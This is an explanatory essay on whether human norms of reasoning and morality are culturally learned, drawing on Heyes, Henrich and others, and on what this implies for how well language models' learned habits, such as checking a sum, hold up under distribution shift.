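# Culturally inherited norms of reasoning and morality in people and language models, and how they hold up in new conditions

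## The question and the terms it needs

Some psychologists and philosophers hold that people learn careful reasoning and moral rules from one another, much as they learn to read, rather than getting them from a specialised instinct. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up many of the same ways of reasoning and judging from an enormous body of human writing. The question is how well these learned habits hold up, in both people and models, when conditions change.

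Addition is a convenient first example. A child at school learns to add two numbers column by column and then check the result, perhaps by subtracting one of the numbers from it. The teacher sets problems using numbers with two or three digits. A language model gets no such lessons, but its training text contains millions of worked sums, some with the checking written out. If the child and the model are then given two 35-digit numbers to add, the rule and the reason for checking are the same, but the problem looks different from anything in the exercise book.

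Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, ran something close to this test on models. They wrote an addition rule into the prompt, asked each model to record every step, and lengthened the numbers from 5 digits to 35, with 100 sums at each length. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, got 90% right at 5 digits and 39% at 35. The larger Llama-3.1-70B went from 82% to zero. Neither is close to the strongest models of 2026. Length alone could explain part of these falls, because people also make more mistakes on longer sums. A clerk who slips at a steady rate and gets 90% of five-digit sums right would get only about 48% of 35-digit sums right, because there are seven times as many steps. Qwen's 39% is not far below that, but Llama got none right where the same calculation predicts about 25%. Even at five digits, only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct sums came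 with a correct record of the steps, which is hard to attribute to length. Most of the time the model reached the right total without carrying out the rule as given.

Researchers disagree about how models reach their totals. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, argue that models learn a set of shortcuts, each linking a few input digits to one output digit. They base this on long multiplication, where models quickly learn to get the first and last digits of the answer right but struggle with the middle ones. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) tracks a model's internal activity through training and concludes that learning to predict text can produce something that works like a calculation procedure. Both could be right about different models, but a correct answer to a short sum does not show whether a model used shortcuts or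 a procedure.

### Gadgets, norms and abilities

The most developed recent account of culturally learned thinking comes from the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes. Heyes defines a *cognitive gadget* as a mental mechanism that a child builds through social interaction and that cultural rather than genetic evolution has shaped. Heyes's summary of her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets* compares these mechanisms with pulleys, carts and engines because people made them and they let human minds go further and faster than the minds of other animals.

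Literacy is a clear example. Heyes (2019) points out in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* that writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, which is too recent for genes specialised for reading to have evolved. Yet reading depends on dedicated mechanisms in the brain. Something other than genes must have specialised them for reading, and the obvious candidate is teaching, in which other people demonstrate, instruct, correct and encourage over several years. Each child builds these mechanisms afresh from general, genetically inherited capacities for attention, memory and learning, and ends up reading much as the people nearby do.

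Literacy shows that culture *can* build a specialised mechanism. Critics dispute whether culture also built the others on Heyes's list, which include language, imitation and the understanding of other minds. For this reason, the BJPS Review of Books' *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets* treats reading as important to the whole argument. It also raises grammar as a challenge, since many linguists think children need some inborn template for it.

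A norm is a standard, unlike a gadget, which is a piece of mental equipment. Two kinds of norm matter here. A *reasoning norm* is a standard for how one ought to think, such as checking a step, setting aside what one already believes while judging an argument, or admitting when one does not know. Philosophers call these epistemic norms. *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes* (Henrich, Blasi and colleagues, 2022) describes them as shaping what people attend to, what they count as evidence and what they find persuasive, and shows how much they vary. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi began his argument against reading character from faces by pointing out that the ancients did not do it, which would count as a flawed appeal to authority in a modern logic textbook.

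A *moral norm* is a standard for how one ought to treat others, which a group upholds by compliance, enforcement and comment. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes these three behaviours: people tend to do what their group approves of, respond favourably or unfavourably to what others do, and talk about what is allowed, required or forbidden. Heyes uses this account for norms of every sort, including rules about who wears which hat. Unlike a hat rule, a prohibition on needless harm may bind everyone at all times. Comment and compliance are separate behaviours, so a person can do either without the other.

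Having a reasoning norm is also different from being able to reason well. Henrich and colleagues review research, going back to the 1960s, on people with and without formal schooling. Asked which of a hatchet, a log, a hammer and a saw does not belong, people with years of schooling usually pick the log, because it is not a tool. People without schooling often don't. They can sort by abstract category after a little training, but it doesn't strike them as the sensible approach. Henrich and colleagues conclude that capacities for reasoning differ little between populations, while habits and views about the best way to think differ a good deal. A person can also follow a norm without reasoning well. Someone who is bad at addition may check every line, as the norm requires, and still get the total wrong.

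### What can go wrong when conditions change

*Distribution shift* is the difference between the cases in a learner's training and the cases it later meets. Going from three-digit sums to four-digit sums is a small shift, and going to 35 digits is a large one. Barman and colleagues criticize some tests of performance on "new" cases for staying so close to the training data that they measure very little. In earlier experiments, small models handled slight shifts but failed abruptly on bigger ones.

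Barman and colleagues connect this with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Every sum they have done fits ordinary addition, but it also fits another function, "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Those past sums don't settle whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5. No one expects a real child to answer 5, but good marks on familiar cases are still compatible with more than one learned rule. New cases can rule out some of the rival rules but not all, since one can always invent a quus that departs from addition beyond the last test. Taken strictly, the puzzle applies to people as much as to models, so it can't by itself show that models are worse off. Kripke's reply was that a community goes on correcting its members. Barman and colleagues answer that a model under test has no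 community to correct it, only a fixed list of questions.

Researchers can investigate this worry with a *perturbation test*. They alter a problem in a way that should not matter, or that matters in a known way, and measure how the answers change. In one original problem from Barman and colleagues, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. In the altered version, a laboratory sells ceramic blanks, and the numbers are larger. Both problems are solved by subtracting two quantities from the first and multiplying the result by the price.

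When a learner does badly after a shift, or a skill disappears from a population, any of three quite different things may have happened.

*Transmission loss* means that a skill or norm disappears because the next generation of learners does not acquire it. For example, shopkeepers might check a column of figures by adding it a second time from the bottom up. Once tills do the adding, apprentices never learn this method, and it disappears when the old shopkeepers retire, even though none of them forgot it.

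*Transfer failure* means that a learner has a skill in one setting but cannot use it on an equivalent problem in another. For example, *Cognitive gadgets* (Heyes, 2019), an essay for general readers, notes that people are good at checking whether anyone is breaking a rule about under-age drinking but bad at the same check when the rule is about an abstract P and Q. They also do well with a rule about keeping loaded guns locked up, and Heyes attributes the advantage to practice in thinking about people.

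*Norm lapse* means that a learner can state and apply a norm but does not follow it in some circumstances. For example, a driver would tell off a friend for reading messages at the wheel, but reads one on a morning when work is waiting. The driver has the norm and knows that it applies in this case.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Suppose a bookkeeper's ledger contains a wrong total. The firm may have stopped teaching new staff to check, the bookkeeper may check sums of money reliably but not hours and minutes, or the bookkeeper may have skipped the check late on a Friday. The wrong total is the same in each case, so telling them apart takes a further observation: an earlier generation that had the skill, a familiar version that the same learner gets right, or a correct statement of the norm from the person who has just broken it. A study of a craft dying out on an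 island therefore does not show whether the last craftsmen could have worked in a new material, and a study of people cheating under pressure does not show that their children will grow up without the rule. The remedies differ too, and more lessons will do little for the driver. The long sums look like transfer failure, but Qwen's records were muddled at five digits, so it may not have been able to apply the rule reliably in the first place.

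### How a model comes by its habits

Four terms from machine learning recur in the experiments on models. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries responses, and training changes it to favour those that score well. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

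An experiment in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all four with the habit of checking. The researchers had two small pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Both models began with similar low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. The researchers traced the gap to differences in the models' chains of thought. Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that were not working, while Llama hardly did either. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in some successful attempts, so it cannot strengthen checking in a model that never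 checks.

They then fine-tuned Llama on worked puzzles that displayed checking, backtracking and similar habits. After reinforcement learning it now did as well as Qwen or better. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one full of filler, left it at roughly 30 to 35%, so extra length was not the cause. Most strikingly, examples that showed the right habits but ended in wrong answers helped just as much as correct ones. This is the distinction between norm and ability again, in a machine: Llama could take over a way of working from examples that got the answer wrong. (Reinforcement learning afterwards did reward correct answers, and two small models on one puzzle are a narrow base.)

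Gandhi and colleagues also looked at where the habits might come from. They sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that checking and backtracking were infrequent. People mostly publish the finished solution. When they pretrained Llama further on text rich in these habits, it caught up with Qwen after reinforcement learning. A control version trained on mathematical text that rarely showed them improved only slightly.

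### The argument under examination

Put together, these ideas suggest an argument about models:

1. People's norms of reasoning and morality are culturally inherited.
2. Tools of thought that are culturally inherited are fragile.
3. Language models get their norms of reasoning and morality from the same culture, by way of text.
4. Therefore the norms of language models are fragile too, and will tend to fail when conditions differ from those of training.

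The claim about people's norms could be wrong if literacy is a poor guide to how people acquire norms of reasoning and morality. Reading is recent, and everyone agrees that children learn it from teachers, but neither is obviously true of fairness or of noticing a contradiction. Heyes's 2019 précis listed moral reasoning as a priority for future work. The 2023 paper on norms offers a framework for testing the cultural account against its rival, but doesn't claim to have shown that the cultural account is right.

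The premise about fragility depends on a word with several meanings. Heyes writes that the theory makes human minds "more agile, but also more fragile" than people had thought. "Fragile" here refers to loss between generations, since wars and epidemics can wipe out both know-how and the means of acquiring it. Heyes is not making a claim about how a person who already has the gadget will handle an unfamiliar problem, and "agile" if anything suggests they would handle it well. Heyes also expects cultural inheritance to be fairly robust even against such loss, for three reasons: selection does not need exact copying, children can get the same gadget from parents, other adults or peers if one of these sources fails, and the lessons are repeated many times. Heyes adds that nobody has yet done the research needed to measure this robustness.

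Whether models inherit the same norms is also uncertain, because a model trained on text that records a norm may not acquire the norm itself. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, proposes that models do capture "cultural intelligence" from their data, and that some of their failures come from a missing cognitive tool. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) leaves open which capacities a learner, human or artificial, can acquire through cultural transmission alone, and suggests using models to find out. Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty because it strengthens habits that score well, so those habits come partly from the scoring as well as from the culture.

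Finally, the conclusion might not follow even if all three premises are true. It doesn't follow if "fragile" means liable to be lost between generations in the second line but liable to fail on new problems in the fourth. A common source does not guarantee a common weakness either. A people can lose its norms if a war removes its teachers, whereas an engineer can copy a trained model exactly. The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to inheritance. The statistician Shalizi argues in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* that there are limits on the patterns models can learn exactly, so they learn approximations instead, often shortcuts that work very badly outside the training distribution. If that is the cause, models would be just as fragile even if every human norm were an instinct, and the conclusion would not depend on the first two premises.

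## Theories of how people acquire norms of reasoning and morality

The claim that people inherit their norms of reasoning and morality from their culture relies heavily on Heyes's theory of cognitive gadgets, but Heyes first developed the theory to explain other abilities. How far it applies to these norms depends on how children build gadgets and on how to tell a gadget from an instinct.

### From starter kit to gadget

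Heyes distinguishes three sources of the information that shapes a mind. Nature is what a child inherits through its genes, nurture is what the child learns from its own experience of the world, and culture is what it inherits from other people through social interaction.

In Heyes's account, genes provide a "starter kit" of modestly altered versions of traits that other animals also have. It includes no programme for language or for understanding other minds. Humans evolved to be more tolerant of one another and keener on social rewards, so a child can learn from many adults besides its mother. Newborns pay special attention to people. They follow a face-like triangle of dark blobs for longer than the same triangle upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than similar synthetic sounds. Humans also have stronger versions of some general abilities, such as working memory, self-control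 and associative learning, which links things that regularly occur together.

Nothing in the kit is a mechanism for a particular task. Imitation is Heyes's most detailed example of how such a mechanism could grow out of it. A boy who copies men standing with their hands behind their backs can't do it by simple matching, because the sight of their arms is nothing like the feeling of moving his own. Heyes thinks that children learn to connect the two one action at a time, whereas many psychologists have supposed that humans are born with a device that does this. When a baby watches its own hand close on a toy, the sight of grasping and the command to grasp occur together, and associative learning links them. Babies can't watch their own faces, so for smiles and frowns they depend on mirrors and on adults who copy them. After enough of this experience, the child can copy an action when it sees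 one. General learning alone has built this specialised mechanism, and the range of actions the child can copy depends on the games, drills and mirrors that its society provides.

There is decent evidence that people learn to imitate. Adults don't normally imitate robots, but after a short training in which they made the same movements as a robot, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people. People who learn a sequence of key presses by watching cannot reproduce it with their hands crossed, which makes sense if they learned links between particular sights and movements. Early reports that newborns imitate had persuaded many psychologists that people have an inborn mechanism for imitation, but a later and much larger study found no imitation of any of the 11 gestures it tested. Heyes concedes that the training experiments favour her explanation without proving it, since the experience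 that changes imitation in adults may not be the one that produces it in infants.

### Telling a gadget from an instinct

For a general test, Heyes extends the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the "poverty of the stimulus". He argued that children know more about grammar than they could have gathered from the speech around them, so some of that knowledge must be inborn. Heyes adds the opposite possibility, wealth, in which a child's surroundings contain enough information to explain the ability. In cases of wealth, researchers can look at how the ability varies between ages, groups within a society, societies and species. If it varies with what a child could find out alone, that points to nurture, and if it varies with what only other people could have passed on, that points to culture.

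*Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets* (Gerrans, 2023) compares the specialised mechanisms of adult minds to apps. Heyes and the nativists, who hold that the specialised part is inborn, agree that adults have these mechanisms and that children need other people to develop them. Heyes thinks cultural learning installs the app, while nativists think genes specify it and cultural learning only initialises it. On either theory, a child who grew up without the right company would lack a working app, which makes it hard to test the theories by studying such children.

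Gerrans also discusses language models, because they learn from text by general statistical methods. In 2020 Manning and colleagues found patterns inside one model that matched grammatical categories nativists had thought a statistical learner could not acquire. This somewhat weakens the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for grammar, although a model trains on far more words than any child hears.

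Heyes relies on evidence such as a study of deaf people in Nicaragua. Deaf children at special boarding schools there invented a sign language, which researchers have followed for several decades. At first it had very few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking, but people who learned it later had more. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas, in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), followed adult and adolescent signers for two years and gave them a test that needed little language. Scientific American described the test as a picture story in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves the room, and the other moves the toy. Anyone who understands that beliefs can be false will expect the boy who left to look under the bed. Adults who had grown up with the early form of the language used few mental-state signs and failed the test. Signers whose language developed during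 the two years also developed an understanding of false belief.

Heyes points out that the signers who did worse were about ten years older than those who did better, so they had had ten more years to watch people, examine their own thoughts and test their guesses. If children worked out for themselves how minds operate, the older group should have done better. Two later works report similar findings. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adults who had never acquired a conventional language, and found that seeing other people interact was not enough for them to understand false beliefs. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children whose language is delayed are also late to understand false beliefs, even on tests that use as few words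 as possible. Their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences like "she thinks that the toy is in the box" predict how well they do.

This is strong evidence that language matters to understanding other minds, but it doesn't show what language does. The early form of Nicaraguan signing was rudimentary in general, so grammar may have mattered more than talk about the mind. The results would also look much the same if mindreading were an inborn capacity that language switches on. And infants and apes look ahead to where a mistaken person is about to search, although nobody has talked to them about beliefs. Heyes attributes this to simpler associations, such as one between a person and the place where that person last looked. Gerrans thinks that could be right, but points out that researchers would then have to explain each experiment separately. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct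 from theory of mind* adds that passing such a test is only part of understanding other people.

### Extending the theory to reasoning

Heyes's book supports its theory with case studies of four abilities: selective social learning (choosing whom to learn from), imitation, mindreading and language. All four are ways of learning from other people, and none is a norm of reasoning. Heyes names causal reasoning as a likely gadget but doesn't give it a case study. The claim that people inherit their standards of careful thought from their culture therefore extends the theory.

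Theories of selective social learning need little extension to cover norms of reasoning, because a rule about whose word to trust is already very close to a reasoning norm. Animals and young children learn more from some individuals mainly because they pay more attention to them. From the age of about four or five, people sometimes use an explicit rule instead, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet. In one experiment, the more adults believed that an adviser wanted to help, the more they followed the adviser's tips. This effect disappeared when the experimenters told them that the adviser did not know which option the tip favoured. Such rules also differ between societies. Fijians, for example, are less inclined than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education.

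O'Madagain (2019), in *Is Reasoning Culturally Transmitted?*, argues for a much larger cultural inheritance. In the opening example, a drinker tries a new bar, finds the stout worse than usual, and concludes that the new bar serves worse stout. But the drinker is comparing a single pint with the best one they can remember from their usual bar. A friend who knows some statistics proposes a better method, in which people who don't know what the question is each score a pint from both bars. A t-test then calculates whether the two sets of scores differ by more than would be expected by chance. William Gosset invented the test more than a century ago while working for Guinness. Very few people could have invented it, but the drinker can learn to use it in minutes. Similarly, long division was a feat for a seventeenth-century mathematician, but nine-year-olds now learn it at school. Each generation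 starts from where the last one stopped, an effect that psychologists call the cultural ratchet.

O'Madagain's own explanation of the t-test makes a common mistake by treating a result below 0.05 as meaning that there is only a 5% probability that the difference is due to chance. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the two bars served equally good stout. This suggests that people can pass on a procedure accurately while distorting its rationale.

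The main opposing view comes from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue in *The Enigma of Reason* that reasoning evolved for argument, to find reasons that will persuade others and to judge the reasons others offer. This would explain why people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already think, while a group whose members disagree but share an interest in the right answer often does better than the same people working separately. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs ten cents and, left alone, never look for a reason to doubt it. In a discussion, someone who has seen that the answer is five cents can usually persuade the others.

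Mercier and Sperber distinguish reasoning from applying a learned method. In their view, the t-test and long division are certainly cultural, but they are tools for solving problems, and using them is not reasoning. O'Madagain grants that a student can apply a formula without knowing why it works, but argues that some learned rules change what a person accepts as a good reason. Someone who has learned how expectations affect judgement will no longer think "it tasted worse to me" settles the matter. This seems a fair reply, and the distinction matters less for norms than for abilities. "Don't rely on a taste test when the taster knows which pint is which" is a standard for how to think, whether or not following it counts as reasoning in Mercier and Sperber's sense.

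It is less clear that culture shapes everyday reasoning to the same degree. In one study that O'Madagain cites, children who held weekly debates on philosophical topics wrote better argumentative essays after a year than children who had conventional lessons. O'Madagain admits that the debates may only have exercised an inborn ability. A 2004 study by Weinstock and colleagues looks like more promising evidence of cultural influence. They showed students debates in which one character commits a fallacy, such as arguing that a claim must be true because most people believe it, and separately asked whether that sort of argument is acceptable in general. Students who saw the general problem were much more likely to reject the particular argument. O'Madagain reasons that an inborn reasoning module should evaluate particular arguments and has no obvious need for general principles. Parents and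 teachers, however, teach general principles all the time, as when they ask a child who was only copying everyone else, "Would you follow them off a cliff too?"

The inference is plausible, but the study alone can't establish it. A bright student might do well on both questions for reasons that have little to do with teaching, or might work out the principle independently from a few bad arguments. To meet Heyes's test, researchers would also need to show that students' ability to recognise the fallacy varies with what they had a chance to learn from other people.

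### Deduction as a product of debate

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes makes a more detailed case about deductive reasoning. In a deductive argument, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, Dutilh Novaes adds that the argument must move in steps that others can follow, and that the reasoner must set aside any beliefs about whether the premises are true. Beginners find this last requirement strange. For example, if all cows are blue, and all blue things are made of stone, then all cows are made of stone. This deduction is valid, but high-school students tend to be mildly indignant when a teacher calls it a good argument. Even when told to judge only whether the conclusion follows, adults in experiments tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject the rest. Dutilh Novaes infers that setting belief aside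 may take specific training, and also cites the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with unschooled Uzbek peasants in the 1930s.

*Deduction as a dialogical device*, by Stovall, summarises Dutilh Novaes's explanation that deduction grew out of a kind of debate in which a prover tries to establish a claim and a sceptic looks for holes in it. To convince a stubborn sceptic, the prover needs small, clear steps and a conclusion that must follow from the premises. Setting belief aside helps each party take up the other's point of view. Dutilh Novaes traces the practice from the public debates of ancient Athens through Plato and Aristotle to the formal disputations of medieval schools. On this account, a mathematician who writes a proof alone plays both prover and sceptic. *The Phylogeny of Deductive Reasoning*, a later chapter of her book, concludes that deduction is a product of culture,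 roughly as the gadget model describes.

Deduction as an explicit discipline is the closest parallel to literacy in the literature on reasoning. Like writing, it has a history that scholars can trace, and students generally need schooling to learn it. The parallel is incomplete because Dutilh Novaes allows that the practice may have taken over older traits with a genetic basis.

The experimental support is more ambiguous. Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *How We Reason, Individually and in Groups*, reports that people do not spontaneously reason by the standards of deduction but come much closer to them in groups. She takes this as partial support for her theory, but it supports Mercier and Sperber's equally well, since a capacity that evolved for argument should also work best in an argument. A better test would be whether people from a society with no tradition of formal debate also start to set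 their beliefs aside when they argue in groups.

### Moral norms

In the nativist theory of morality that Sripada and Stich set out in 2006, people are born with mechanisms for handling rules. One mechanism detects signs that a norm is in force and works out what it requires. Another stores the rule and makes the person want to comply with it and to punish anyone who doesn't. Nativists don't usually claim that the rules themselves are inborn, and everyone accepts that people learn from those around them whether they may marry a cousin. Sripada and Stich argued that norms exist in every society and matter a great deal to survival and reproduction. They also pointed out that normative behaviour appears early, and that people follow norms, and even pay to punish strangers who break them, when they have nothing to gain.

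Heyes replies that none of this requires inborn mechanisms specific to norms. Societies with similar problems and similar general abilities could all have arrived at norms of some kind. A skill can also be important without being inborn. Reading, for example, is important but learned. Young children get plenty of information about norms without formal lessons, because adults reveal their attitudes in emotional reactions and passing remarks. People pay to punish strangers in laboratory games, but in everyday life they rarely punish strangers when no one is watching, so the players may partly want to impress the experimenter.

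Heyes also cites evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right. When experimenters told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listens to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained why in phrases like "that's not allowed". Heyes argues that a mechanism dedicated to what people *ought* to do should not be so easily influenced by what they usually do. A nativist could answer that what most people do is decent evidence of what they expect of others, so the finding counts less against nativism than Heyes suggests.

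Her own theory has two layers. The lower layer is implicit, meaning fast, automatic and largely unconscious, and relies on inherited general processes that serve many other functions in many other species. At this layer, compliance requires only learning from reward. For example, a toddler who hands over a toy and gets a hug is more likely to hand over a toy next time. Enforcement can be just as simple, because people and other animals tend to like what is familiar and find the unexpected slightly unpleasant. A child is therefore less friendly to someone who does something odd, and this unfriendliness acts as a punishment even though the child has no rule in mind and doesn't intend to correct anyone.

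The upper layer is explicit and consists of slower, more deliberate thinking in concepts and language-like rules. It becomes steadily more influential in middle childhood, as children start to represent what other people expect as well as what they do, and it makes comment possible. Heyes thinks that children construct this layer out of general reasoning and mindreading, largely by talking with adults and other children. Only the explicit layer is a gadget. The evidence for its cultural origin is mostly correlational. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, the quality of their conversations with parents and friends about moral questions predicts how their moral reasoning develops. Among people aged 5 to 86, scores on a well-known set of moral reasoning tests rise with years of formal education. Those tests score the reasons people give for their judgements, so part of the rise may reflect practice in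 the kind of justification that schools reward.

If the theory is right, people should often break norms they endorse, because habit and past reward still drive much of what adults do, while explicit thought supplies the rules they quote. Heyes writes that explicit moral thought "often struggles to get a grip on behavior", and some psychologists believe that much moral commentary is after-the-fact justification.

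Heyes (2022) answered her critics in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*. The philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews had objected that defining norms by behaviour still relies on rules, because complying always means complying with a rule. Heyes replies that compliant behaviour is whatever part of a person's behaviour the group's reactions sustain. If newcomers to a troop of vervet monkeys took up the local diet because the residents rewarded them for it, they would be complying, and no monkey would need a mental rule. This definition works well for compliance and enforcement, but comment is harder to describe without rules. Heyes accepts that comment often states rules, but denies that this proves a mental rule produced it.

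Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy, who study young children, think that Heyes makes the lower layer too simple. They agree with much of the case against the nativists, but take a middle position in which toddlers have no special machinery for norms but do have an early capacity to share intentions with others, and with it some sense of how "we" do things. They cite experiments in which two- and three-year-olds protest selectively at a puppet's mistakes. Many of these experiments controlled for how familiar the actions were. Heyes answers that they confirm the predictions of the shared-intention theory without testing it against another theory that predicts something different. Her earlier paper proposed such a test, in which researchers would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does, then see whether they protest when a puppet copies the adult, as they should if general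 learning drives the protest. Her complaint about method is reasonable, but controlling for familiarity does remove one of the two simple causes her account depends on, and leaves learning from reward to explain the rest.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a more basic doubt, about the upper layer. He suggests that thinking about norms may be ordinary thinking about a special subject, in which case children don't build a separate mechanism for it. Heyes allows that Sterelny may be right and calls her own view a hunch. Her view rests partly on research about a single reasoning puzzle, conducted mostly with Western participants, and partly on resemblances to literacy. Even if Sterelny is right, people could still inherit their moral norms culturally, as things to think about with abilities they already have.

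### Which parts of careful thought are most plausibly cultural

The best candidates for cultural inheritance are the parts of reasoning and morality that most resemble reading, in that they are recent inventions, people learn them through long instruction, and they vary with schooling. Formal methods such as the t-test clearly qualify, and so do the deliberate methods of lawyers and moral philosophers. Heyes compares the latter to algebra because generations of scholars designed them for a purpose. Setting aside one's beliefs to follow an argument is a slightly weaker candidate. It has a traceable history, and many adults find it hard even when an experimenter asks them to do it.

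Named fallacies and rules about whom to trust probably belong with these, though the evidence is thinner. Logic textbooks teach the names, but nobody has ruled out that a child could notice without being taught that a popular opinion can be wrong.

A basic sense of good and bad reasons is a weaker candidate for a cultural gadget. O'Madagain notes that children of three or four are already more convinced by a speaker who gives a reason than by one who repeats the claim, and give more weight to "I saw the ball in the box" than to "I hope the ball is in the box". They cannot recognise an argument with false premises as valid until adolescence. An ability that appears early may still be learned, as Heyes insists about norms, but this one fits Mercier and Sperber's evolved capacity at least as well as it fits a gadget. A small child's wish for approval and unease at odd behaviour are also weaker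 candidates, and Heyes herself assigns them to the genetically inherited layer.

The motive for using a standard is harder to explain. School can teach someone how to check a sum and when it is worth doing, but that doesn't explain why some people check when nobody will ever look. Heyes agrees with critics that she says too little about the feeling of obligation in her account of norms.

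## Loss between generations, in human groups and in models trained on model output

In Heyes's phrase "more agile, but also more fragile," "fragile" refers to the risk of loss in transmission between generations, which a war or an epidemic can cause. A group that stopped teaching its children to read would lose the skill and whatever the children might have learned from books. Something close to this happened in mainland Greece, where people stopped writing after the palaces fell around 1200 BC and started again about four centuries later in a different script.

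Heyes expects gadgets to survive partly because children have several sources to learn from and get the same lessons many times. These are good reasons to think a gadget will outlast one bad teacher, but they are less reassuring when a disaster strikes every source at once. That is a risk in a group of a hundred people, where a child's parents, friends and the other adults all come from the same few households.

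In *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, the philosopher Brown doubts that gadgets make minds agile. Heyes thinks gadgets have stayed cultural, instead of gradually becoming genetic, because they have to keep up with fast-changing surroundings. Brown compares them with a bow and a human forearm. A bowyer can see how a bow works, change the design on purpose, and build a new one at any age. People can't inspect their own mechanism for imitation, and after early childhood they can adjust it but not build a new one. Brown therefore expects gadgets to evolve more like forearms than like bows.

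If that is right, a gadget should be fairly secure in the person who has it, but a community could give up a practice that the gadget depends on without realising the effect. On Heyes's account, dancing in time with others helps to build the ability to imitate. But people dance for pleasure and company, so if the dances ended, they would have no reason to connect this with children imitating less well. Brown makes an exception to this resistance to change for what a gadget works on, and a person can learn a new norm at any age. So a reasoning norm such as checking a sum should be easier to acquire than the ability to imitate, and probably easier to lose.

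### How a small population can lose a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offers a mathematical model of how a skill could disappear without any war or epidemic. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. If there are enough learners, the best of them will probably match or surpass the person they copied, and the next generation will copy that learner instead. If there are too few, the highest skill level falls a little with each generation.

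The average skill in the population changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, a is how far the most common attempt falls short of the master, and b measures how widely the attempts vary. The formula gives the change as the first of two gaps minus the second. The best of N people is, on average, b ln N above the group's mean, and the average learner is a − 0.577b below that best person. The 0.577 appears because the model's distribution of attempts has a longer tail on the good side, which puts the average attempt a little above the most common one. Variety among learners helps because the next generation copies only the best attempt.

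Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e raised to the power (a/b − 0.577). That is about 616 learners for a skill with a/b = 7 and about 1,670 for one with a/b = 8, and each further increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the number by about 2.7. Skills with these ratios are very hard to pass on. Only about one learner in 1,100 outdoes the master when a/b is 7, and about one in 3,000 when it is 8. In a population of 1,000 learners with b = 1, the easier skill improves by about half a unit per generation and the harder one declines by about half a unit, so the same population can improve at one skill while losing another.

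Most of the examples in the 2004 paper are crafts, but it also mentions knowledge of medicinal plants. In a reply to a critic, Henrich (2006) explained that he meant "skill" to include knowledge, so the model could in principle apply to a difficult method of reasoning.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Tasmania had an estimated 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates from this that any one craft had 800 to 1,000 potential learners, which is between the two break-even points above. At that time, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many sorts of net. Tasmanian stone tools had become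 somewhat finer, and the model allows for such improvement in simpler crafts.

The best evidence that Tasmanians lost skills they once had comes from bone tools. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared soon afterwards. Henrich suggests that people also stopped making warm clothing, since they had probably used some of these tools to make it. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, but they are weaker evidence of a lost skill, because the archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the earlier ones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals.

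*Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, by the anthropologist Dwight Read, raises the possibility that Tasmanians' technology was adequate, in which case they may just have stopped needing these things. In answer, Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is similar and people hunted much the same kinds of animal. The people there had bows, seal nets, barbed fishing spears and sewn capes. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had never lost touch with their neighbours to the north. The comparison makes it harder to believe that people on a cool, wet coast have no use for such equipment, though one comparison can't show that population made the difference.

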